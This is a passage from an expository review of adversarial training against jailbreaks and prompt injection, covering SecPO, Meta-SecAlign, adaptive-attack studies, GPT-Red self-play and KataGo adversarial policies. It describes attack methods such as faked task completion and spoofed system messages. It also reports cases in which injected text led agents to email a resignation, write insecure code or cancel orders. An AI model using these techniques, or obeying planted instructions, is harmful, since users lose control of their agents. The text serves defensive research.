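DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from its results against inpainting, the attack it was trained on. Against the other attacks it did about as well as CAT, slightly worse on GCG and slightly better on PAIR. The training and test behaviours came from different benchmarks, so the model didn't just memorise prompts. But R2D2 also looked excellent against the attack it trained on, and DAT's main results don't include translated or past-tense requests, even though failures on these motivated the method.

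In the fifth row, diffusion prompts alone protected well against inpainting but hardly at all against Best-of-N. Adding the embedding attack cut Best-of-N's success from 88% to zero. Continuous training seems to protect well against scrambled or slightly altered versions of familiar requests, and new prompts extend that protection to other phrasings.

Hu and colleagues support their argument with a bound. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over real harmful prompts and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. If the loss never exceeds $M$, and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most $\eta$ on average (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts), then

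$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

If the loss simply counts failures, $M=1$, and $\eta=0.1$ would put the true failure rate within 20 percentage points of the rate on diffusion prompts. At $\eta=0.5$ the bound is uninformative, and nobody knows $\eta$ for real harmful requests. The bound also assumes random samples from the diffusion model, whereas DAT keeps only the most effective 16 in 1,000. This selection mattered, since training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour stopped inpainting in only 39% of cases, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective.

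### Six failures with prompt injection

Training against embedding attacks has worked less well as a defence against prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted an attack fast enough to use in training a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. Even the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about a minute of GPU time per example, or roughly 320 hours for one pass through the paper's 19,157 training pairs, so the researchers tried continuous attacks first.

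They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each planted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The attack tuned these embeddings to make the model follow the instruction, and training then taught the model to answer the user's request instead. They tried three placements (scattered through the instruction, between sentences, or at the end), each with five and with ten attack steps. They compared the resulting models with one trained on fixed text injections, without any search.

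| Training on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | Knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Scattered, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| At the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
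| At the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six beat fixed text. More attack steps made the models more secure but less capable. The best two still let through about 37 more attacks than fixed text did in 9,160 test cases. Chen and colleagues dropped the approach and searched for text attacks instead.

The test may have missed a benefit because it used six fixed injection templates, much like the ones in the fixed-text training. That training had already cut the attack success rate to 1.8%, which left almost no room for improvement. But attackers who searched for new wording broke the same model in about 85–95% of cases, and Chen and colleagues didn't run those stronger attacks on the six continuous versions. The jailbreak experiments did test CAT against attacks that search for a weakness.

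Resisting jailbreaks also differs from resisting planted instructions. A model can resist a jailbreak by recognising a harmful topic and refusing, and refusing too often barely lowers its score on a security test. A planted instruction may be harmless, such as a request for an anagram, and the model should ignore it only because of where it appears. The model must also go on to do what the user asked, which a general tendency to refuse doesn't help with.

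The model may have learned to ignore text containing the ten extra embeddings, which appeared in every planted instruction during training and in none during testing. Kurakin and colleagues' classifier similarly learned to read labels from FGSM's changes. CAT offers a similar shortcut because it attacks only the harmful prompts, but CAT models also refused harmful requests with no attack, so they can't have depended on it. Testing Chen and colleagues' models on the same injections with and without the tuned embeddings would show whether those models depended on the embeddings.

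The loss function is another possible cause. All six versions used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy that also reads the injected text. Xhonneux and colleagues had found that this kind of training became unstable when the copy read the attacked prompt, so they gave the copy the clean prompt instead. Chen and colleagues later made the same change for their text attacks, which helped, but they did not try it with embeddings.

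## Do language models trained on fixed attacks withstand attackers that search?

The fixed-text training that beat all six embedding attacks comes from a defence called Meta-SecAlign. It stopped nearly all fixed injections, but a real attacker can read the model's answer, reword the injection and try again. Many defences have not been tested against attackers who do this.

### Three defences and their training examples

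Circuit Breakers is a jailbreak defence that fine-tunes models on harmful answers to disrupt the models' internal states. Schwinn and Geisler later broke it with embedding attacks.

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign defend against prompt injection. StruQ puts untrusted material, such as a web page, in a different type of message from the user's request. The software that assembles the model's input prevents text in the page from ending its own message and starting a trusted one. Fine-tuning on simulated injections then teaches the model to follow instructions only from trusted messages.

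Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) use the same separation in *Meta-SecAlign*. They start with ordinary pairs of an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They then plant an instruction from another pair, such as a question about yoga, in the data. The undefended model's answer to the clean request becomes the preferred answer, and its answer to the planted instruction alone becomes the rejected one. The researchers train the model on these answers with DPO, without searching for injections that work. In 90% of the examples, the planted instruction goes before or after the data, and in the other 10% it follows a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished.

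SecAlign, the earlier version, put every injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, a test suite in which an agent uses tools for tasks such as email and banking, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A Llama-3.3-70B defended this way completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks and sometimes returned an empty answer. Moving about half of the injections to the start raised this to 84.5%. The attack success rate also rose, from 0% to 1.9%, probably because an agent that does very little also carries out few injections.

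It also mattered who wrote the sample answers. With the same method for planting injections, the attack success rate on SEP, a collection of everyday tasks with planted instructions, was 4.0% when the model wrote its own sample answers and 36.2% when GPT-5 wrote them.

With both improvements, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP, from 53.8% to 0.5% on the InjecAgent benchmark, and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues also tested GCG, but these figures all come from static attacks, which are not adapted to the target model.

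### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked these three defences and nine others. Of the nine, three add protective prompts, four filter suspicious text and two, including MELON, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. All the attacks repeatedly propose candidates, score the model's responses and use the best candidates to propose more.

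Four kinds of attacker ran this loop. The first was a gradient search based on GCG. The second was a language model that learned by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts on each sample. The third was a genetic search that used a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 attempts per case. The fourth was a group of over 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence and mostly used that defence's own benchmark, so their results don't rank the defences.

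The reinforcement-learning attacker reached a 100% attack success rate (ASR) against Circuit Breakers on the harmful requests in *HarmBench*. It also broke StruQ in every case tested, often by making planted text look like a message from the system. The ASRs originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them.

The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from a reported 2% with static attacks to 96% with genetic search. The next table gives Nasr and colleagues' own AgentDojo measurements, which include a slightly higher static rate. The last column counts only the cases in which the search succeeded.

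| Model | Static ASR | ASR under genetic search | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign, built on the same model | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Training on fixed injections stopped most fixed injections, but it prevented only 4% of the search's successes and delayed the rest by a couple of dozen attempts. GPT-5 Mini stopped every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded against it in three quarters of cases.

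People found attacks that the search missed. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the participants, because a scenario counted as a success if any of them succeeded, whereas the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

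Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern as in image models, where training on weak or precomputed attacks failed and only training on attacks optimised inside the training loop gave real robustness. Their results support the claim that training on weak or precomputed attacks also fails for language models. They could not test whether optimising attacks inside the training loop gives language models real robustness, because none of the three trained defences involved searching for new attacks against the model as it learned.

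### Too few strategies

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on smaller models and compared the most successful static attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

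Part of this gap comes from the choice of test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on 40 that the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. The highest ASR on Qwen3-4B, which has no defence, rose from 46.2% to 57.5%. Meta-SecAlign's rose much more, from 4.5% to 25.0%, so the search probably caused most of that increase.

The 25% success rate is also far below the 96% that attacks reached against Meta-SecAlign in the earlier tests. The two tests used different base models, but they also used different attackers. He et al. gave their genetic search 200 attempts and a small attacking model with four billion parameters, while Nasr et al. allowed 800 attempts and used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A report that a defence withstands "adaptive attacks" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the attacker's model, number of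 attempts and success rate on an undefended model.

He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to training examples that cover too few strategies. An injection can claim that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun, or it can list the attacker's task as an ordinary item of work. A model trained against one of these may not recognise the other.

Training on attacks found by search doesn't necessarily protect a model against a wider range of attacks. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added injections from RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to a set of static ones. Once RL-Hammer found a wording that worked, it kept producing close variants, and its output concentrated on two templates. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the combined set, the attack success rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

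On average, the training helped, though the model remained easy to break. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% across five unseen static families, and from 57.5% to 40.0% under genetic search. The researchers nevertheless describe the result as a failure to improve robustness against unseen strategies.

Their own defence, RETA, rewards the training attacker for variety. A language model describes the strategy behind each new injection, and a judge rates from 1 to 5 how fully a list of known strategies explains it. For a rating of $s$, the attacker earns a bonus of

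$$1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

A familiar strategy earns no reward, and a completely new one earns 1. Every 50 steps, the researchers add successful new strategies to the list of familiar ones, so repeating them stops earning a reward. The defended model then trains on all the successful injections. It earns rewards for ignoring the injection, completing the user's task, and explaining before each action how it follows from the user's request.

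Under genetic search, a defender trained only on static attacks failed in 20 of the 40 cases. One trained on the varied attacks failed in 7, and the full method failed in 3. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of search, because the varied attacks were also the only ones that an attacker had optimised. A more direct test of the bonus gave a smaller difference. After five rounds of attack generation, an unseen attack succeeded against defenders 20% of the time if the attacker had earned the bonus, and 25% if it had not.

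### The same training with searched attacks

*SecPO* (October 2026), which has the same lead author as *Meta-SecAlign*, contains the most direct test of whether search during training helps. Chen and colleagues kept Meta-SecAlign's model, data and loss, but replaced each fixed injection with the best of 240 attempts against the model being trained.

PAIR generated the attacks by running eight parallel searches for each example. Each search started from a different template, such as a claim of authority or urgency, and revised the attack 29 times. After each attempt, a judge model rated how far the target model had followed the injection, from 1 to 10, and suggested improvements. Training used the highest-scoring attempt, even if it had failed.

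This adds up to 4.6 million attempts for 19,157 examples. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, not counting the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. That is close to the 320 hours one pass of gradient-based text attacks would have needed, so the search saved little compute. But it produced readable text of the kind real attackers plant, and its calls could run in parallel.

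Chen and colleagues tested the models with three attackers not used in training. A genetic search and TAP, a method that explores a branching tree of rewrites, each had up to 800 attempts per case. The third, PISmith, trains a new attacking model against each defended model. It made only ten attempts per test case, but its training had already used about 15,000 attempts on 100 other examples. An attack counted as successful only if all nine votes from three judging models agreed. A manual check of 1,024 responses found no errors in these verdicts.

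The table gives attack success rate (ASR) on SEP. The static column covers 9,160 cases with six injection templates each, and the other columns cover 1,024 cases. For Llama, "searched" means attacks against the current model. For Qwen, it means stored attacks from the Llama run. The SecPO loss is a modified DPO loss.

| Model | Training attacks | Loss | Static | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
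| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed | DPO | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched | DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Searched | SecPO | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | – | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed | DPO | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched | DPO | 5.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
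| Qwen3.6-27B | Searched | SecPO | 1.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On Llama, training on searched attacks alone cut the genetic search's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%. With the new loss, it fell to 12.3%. The training attacker was weaker than the test attackers, with less than a third as many attempts as the genetic search and TAP.

The first and last defended Llama models failed at similar rates on the static test, 1.8% and 1.4%, but under genetic search one failed about seven times as often as the other. The static test also ranked some models in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the better model. Adding searched attacks while keeping DPO made both Llama and Qwen much harder to break, but they looked slightly less secure on the static test.

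Usefulness changed little. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, Llama averaged 46.9% before any defence training and 47.5% after the full method.

### Why the loss matters

DPO judges the model in training against a frozen copy of the undefended model. Let $y_u$ be the answer to the user's request and $y_i$ the answer to the injection. For an input $x_{\text{inj}}$ that contains an injection, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

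$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_u\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x_{\text{inj}})}-\log\frac{p_0(y_u\mid x)}{p_0(y_i\mid x)}\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how strongly the current model $p_\theta$ prefers the right answer, and the second measures the same preference in the frozen copy $p_0$. In DPO, the frozen copy also receives the injection, so $x=x_{\text{inj}}$. In SecPO, it receives the clean input, so $x=x_{\text{clean}}$, as in Xhonneux and colleagues' CAPO.

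Chen and colleagues argue that DPO ties the model to its original version, which obeys injections. They would prefer to compare it with an ideal model that ignores injections but otherwise behaves like the original. No such model exists, but its response to an injected training input is easy to infer, because it would be the same as the original model's response to the clean input.

For any one example, both losses push the weights in the same direction. They differ in how hard they push, which is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Suppose an injection works well on the frozen copy, so that the second logarithm is −50 with the injection and +50 without it. Training has so far brought the current model to 0, where it finds the two answers equally likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, DPO gives

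$$m=0.1\times(0+50)=5,\qquad \sigma(-m)\approx0.007$$

and SecPO gives

$$m=0.1\times(0-50)=-5,\qquad \sigma(-m)\approx0.993$$

SecPO corrects the example about 150 times as strongly as DPO. Under DPO, training has almost stopped correcting the example because the model already does much better on it than the frozen copy, even though the model is still as likely to obey the injection as to ignore it.

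This may explain why a better loss can help as much as a better attack. DPO reduces the weight of injections soonest when they most mislead the frozen copy, so some of the strength added by the search is wasted. In a comparison on fixed attacks, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the injected answer to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

Whether the training attacks or the new loss helps more depends on the model and the test. Under genetic search, training on stored attacks found by search cut the attack success rate on Llama by a factor of 3.1, and the new loss cut it by a further factor of 2.4. On Qwen, the factors were 1.5 for the attacks and 4.6 for the loss. Against PISmith, they were 14.5 for the attacks and 3.6 for the loss.

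Chen and colleagues did not run the three attackers on a model trained with both the new loss and fixed injections, so it is unclear whether the loss provides much of its benefit without any search or needs strong attacks to be useful.

### Reusing the attacks on a larger model

Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times the size of Llama, was trained on the injections that the search had found for Llama, with no new search. Training took seven hours on eight GPUs. With the new loss, Qwen was about as robust as Llama against genetic search and TAP, and more robust against PISmith.

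The stored attacks also improved SecOPD, a separate training method for models that reason before answering. Replacing only the injections in its training data with the stored attacks cut the attack success rate under genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%. This second controlled comparison also favours searched attacks, although the researchers switched reasoning off for the test.

Stored attacks are fixed by the time the second model trains on them, so their success casts some doubt on the idea that search must always target the current model. RETA's training attacks also helped, though they came from searches against an undefended model. The stored Llama attacks at least came from searches against a model as it improved. That training lasted about 75 updates, and after the 30th the search rarely found an injection that worked. Many of the stored injections had therefore probably failed against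 Llama, yet Qwen still learned something from the collection that it had not learned from fixed templates.

Training against a weaker attacker can evidently be enough if that attacker searches. The evidence that it should search against the current model is less complete. Attacks generated in advance gave weaker protection in *MixAT*'s jailbreak experiments, but for prompt injection, none of these studies compared training on fresh and stored attacks using the same model. Qwen's 60.9% under DPO, compared with Llama's 29.2%, may reflect the stale attacks, but the models also differ in size and ability.

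### Attacks that still succeed

The protection carried over to agents, even though the training data contained no agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 attempts each, genetic search broke the undefended Qwen model in 65, the Meta-SecAlign version in 63 and the SecPO version in seven. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget, while the training attacks came from a much lighter Gemini model. With only 80 cases, the true attack success rate against the SecPO version could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%. Successful attacks also cost more against the SecPO version, averaging $34.90 each compared with $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign, though the SecPO figure is based on only seven successes.

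The test attackers resemble the training attacker. PAIR, TAP and the genetic search all ask a language model to rewrite an injection in response to a judge's feedback. PISmith learns its own strategy, but it too writes ordinary text and learns from the defended model's responses. Tests with other kinds of attack give some further evidence of robustness. GCG succeeded in only 5.8% of cases against the final Llama model. An attack that optimises instructions written onto images never succeeded against the final Qwen model in up to 1,600 attempts, though it had broken the Meta-SecAlign version in 77–100% of cases. But Chen and colleagues did not hold a competition for human attackers, and it was human attackers who broke every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' comparison.

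The main experiments also exclude reasoning. The agent must know which inputs to trust, because this training does not teach the model to ignore an attacker's text that arrives under a trusted label.

Chen and colleagues examined the seven successful attacks from AgentDojo and 140 from DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, which they tested with 1,838 cases. Many of the attacks resembled social engineering, presenting an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the job. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a project file, the tests also required new code with a weak security function. The agent made the repair and also wrote and ran that code.

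In 75 of the 140 DTaP cases, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the requested result would have seen nothing wrong. Agents can't refuse every step a document suggests, because project files often list steps the work requires. To reject the harmful steps, a model has to judge what the user authorised. The training examples give it little practice at this, because the planted task usually has nothing to do with the request.

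## What happens when the training attacker grows stronger with the model?

*SecPO*'s search rarely found a working injection late in training, because the model had improved while the attacker stayed the same. Once almost every training attack fails, training on more of them does little to correct the model's remaining weaknesses. The developer can then give the attacker more compute, build it on a more capable model, or train it alongside the model so that both improve.

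### More compute on both sides

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were classifiers that judged, for example, whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, or which of two conversations was less harmful. An attack on a classifier has a clear definition of success, which is turning a correct answer into a wrong one. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text. GCG used gradients to choose the tokens, BEAST built the string one token at a time without gradients, and a baseline picked tokens at random.

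Before any adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

More attack compute helped much more predictably. If $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the compute spent on the attack, the results roughly follow

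$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

The fraction $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is the odds of success, so each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by $2^a$. If $a=1$, doubling the compute raises a success rate of 1% to about 2%, and one of 50% to 67%. The formula has no plateau below 100%, which fits the slow, steady rise that testers see when they give text attacks more attempts.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues generated 200 attacks against the current model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples from the pool and from clean text, favouring attacks that were recent or still caused a high loss. They lengthened the GCG attack from 8 to 64 steps over the run, because the model eventually resisted almost any attack of a fixed length. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, usually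 with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more compute, since each round ran a larger network.

Some of this robustness carried over to attacks not seen in training. Models trained against GCG with up to 64 steps also became more robust to GCG with 128 steps and to BEAST, a weaker attack. Robustness carried over less well when the adversarial string was moved. With the string 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. With the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

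Training on the random strings was a poor substitute for training on attacks found by search. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained little. Howe and colleagues suspect that it teaches small models something simple that large models don't need to learn, such as ignoring odd suffixes.

To compare the two sides, they measured how much compute $A$ an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the developer has spent compute $D$ on adversarial training. For each model size, the relationship was close to

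$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

Doubling the training compute therefore increases the compute the attacker needs, but by less than a factor of two. If $s$ were 0.5, the developer would have to quadruple its training compute to double the attacker's. The exponent was lower when the attacker used a method or position that training had not covered.

Larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The exponent also depends on how efficiently the developer finds training attacks. GCG is slow, and Howe and colleagues note that attacks on internal representations might change the balance between attacker and defender, though they did not test this.

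### The capability gap

Attackers are limited by more than compute. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used 22 language models to attack 29 others, in more than 600 pairings. They fine-tuned the attackers to stop them refusing, then allowed each up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The attackers used PAIR, TAP and two other methods that put the request in ordinary language, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

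They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and defined the gap between an attacker's score $m_a$ and a target's score $m_t$ as

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(m_a)-\operatorname{logit}(m_t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For most targets, the logit of the attack success rate rose in a straight line with this gap. The median line was

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

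If the attacker and the target both score 62%, about the level of the best attacker in the study, the line predicts a success rate of 31%. If the target improves to 80% and the attacker stays at 62%, the prediction falls to 9%. A training attacker that never changes would therefore find fewer weaknesses in each new generation of a model, even if each still had many.

The line describes a correlation, and more capable models may also have had better safety training. Four early Llama models were far more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues think the models' safety training explains this. That training made the Llama 2 models refuse too much, and for Llama-3-8B it seems to have included adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

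Test scores also measure attacking skill only roughly. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in subjects such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion. Panfilov and colleagues warn that a model trained specifically to attack could be much better at it than its general ability suggests, although the specialised attackers they knew of often failed against newer targets.

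### How GPT-Red learns to attack

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker of this kind, which targeted the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for injections that worked. Before submitting an injection, the attacker could test it in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see. One injection, in an email, made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks like these, giving priority to those that still worked, and released the new version.

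*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) extends this to self-play, in which attacker and defender train at the same time. It builds most of its training environments from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach models useful skills, such as searching the web, reading email and writing code. In each environment, the attacker may change only something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result, the body of an email or a few local files.

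A round of self-play begins with a task and one of several defenders. The training software chooses a place for the attack and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory or send out a private key. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts, tests and revises an attack, then submits a final version. Automatic checks, some in ordinary code and some using language models, give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules. The software inserts a valid attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues the task from there. The attacker earns a reward for achieving its goal. The defender earns one for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it can't do well by giving up whenever it sees something suspicious. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

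The attacker tests its drafts with a tool that runs the defender on them and returns the defender's actions, a judge's feedback and often the defender's token probabilities. GPT-Red learned to write programs that try many variants at once. In one case, it found a secret number by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. The tool makes queries more productive. In an experiment with a different, untrained attacker, revising one attack step by step succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

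Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defenders with different weaknesses rewards an attacker for finding out what works on each. After they trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders, attacks that broke one defender often failed on the others.

GPT-Red's full training run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red is a good test of the capability-gap curve because its general ability should be close to GPT-5.5's. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two models did about equally well on the easy ones, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Training had made GPT-Red a better attacker than its starting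 model, as Panfilov and colleagues warned could happen.

GPT-Red also did well in scenarios outside its training, including the ones where it beat human testers. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it wrote attacks without testing them. It did much better with the query tool, so GPT-Red's lead comes partly from the tool and partly from training. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. In a more realistic trial, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

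### What the defenders gained

A smaller experiment gives the most direct evidence that training the attacker makes the model more robust. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model with the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. They then measured robustness to held-out direct prompt injections, which are user messages meant to override the developer's instructions. The model trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Self-play also uses compute to update the attacker, so the ranking doesn't show which method gives the most robustness for a given amount of compute.

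GPT-5.6 trained on attacks that GPT-Red produced after GPT-Red's own training had finished. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model from four months earlier. Normal capabilities were unaffected, and the model did not refuse more legitimate requests. But successive production models differ in many ways, and the earlier ones had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the sixfold drop doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red.

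Wallace and colleagues directly tested whether training against weaker attacks protects against stronger ones. They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often each succeeded over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. In other tests, they held out entire datasets and the domain of agentic coding. By the end of training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks across these tests. Its resistance extended to attacks it had not seen in training, although the weaker and stronger attacks came from the same very capable attacker.

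Wallace and colleagues then let GPT-Red attack the finished model directly, using the query tool. On average, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This rate is per attempt, so it can't be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a large collection that people had written for an earlier competition, apart from one that the grader had misjudged, but those attacks were all static.

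A demanding test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during testing, but its weights came from training against earlier defenders, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's style of attack. Experiments with the board game Go show how much difference a newly trained attacker can make.

### Nine rounds of Go

KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a much weaker program could still beat it. The weaker program lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe until its opponent captured it. The attacking program lost to human amateurs, who could easily see the threat. KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training games, and KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker. After another 1,155 GPU-days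 of training, the attacker could beat KataGo again, winning 47% of games.

Go should be a favourable case for the defender because the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, KataGo is already superhuman, and learning to stop an attack needn't conflict with playing well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and also ran nine rounds of training themselves. In each round, they trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

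The table shows how often attackers beat different versions of KataGo. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play. The compute column compares the attacker's total training compute, including that of earlier versions it started from, with its target's.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's compute | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
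| 2022, undefended | Original | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring attack, trained further | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
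| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |

KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular attacker. When its developer added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 version, the ring attack's success rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's fell from 91% to zero. But Tseng and colleagues needed only 293 GPU-days to retrain an older ring attacker to beat the May 2024 version in most games.

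The nine rounds gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker won easily when KataGo searched little, but almost never when KataGo searched more. Another new attacker similarly won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The ninth-round attacker, which had built on all the earlier ones, still won 42% of games at a very high level of search. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against it.

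Over nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders. In some of the middle rounds, the attackers improved so slowly that Tseng and colleagues stopped training them early, which left KataGo with only a weak opponent to learn from. This helps explain why developers look for faster attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest attacks on internal representations as one way to make more rounds feasible.

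To test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness, they also replaced its convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer. A retrained ring attacker beat the new program in 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues cite concurrent work on a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust to known ring positions but still vulnerable. They suspect the cause may lie in ordinary self-play, where a program faces only an opponent that shares its weaknesses.

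The defended program's record would have looked excellent against attackers from its own training, but it failed against attackers trained after its defences were complete. OpenAI has not published results from an equivalent test of GPT-5.6. The comparison is limited because KataGo met one attacker at a time, while GPT-Red trained against many defenders in a wide range of environments, and a language model may generalise better from the attacks it sees. The Go attackers also needed hundreds of GPU-days and unlimited games against their target, whereas a company can restrict the number of attempts against a model that people reach only through its service.

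### Self-play with a single small model

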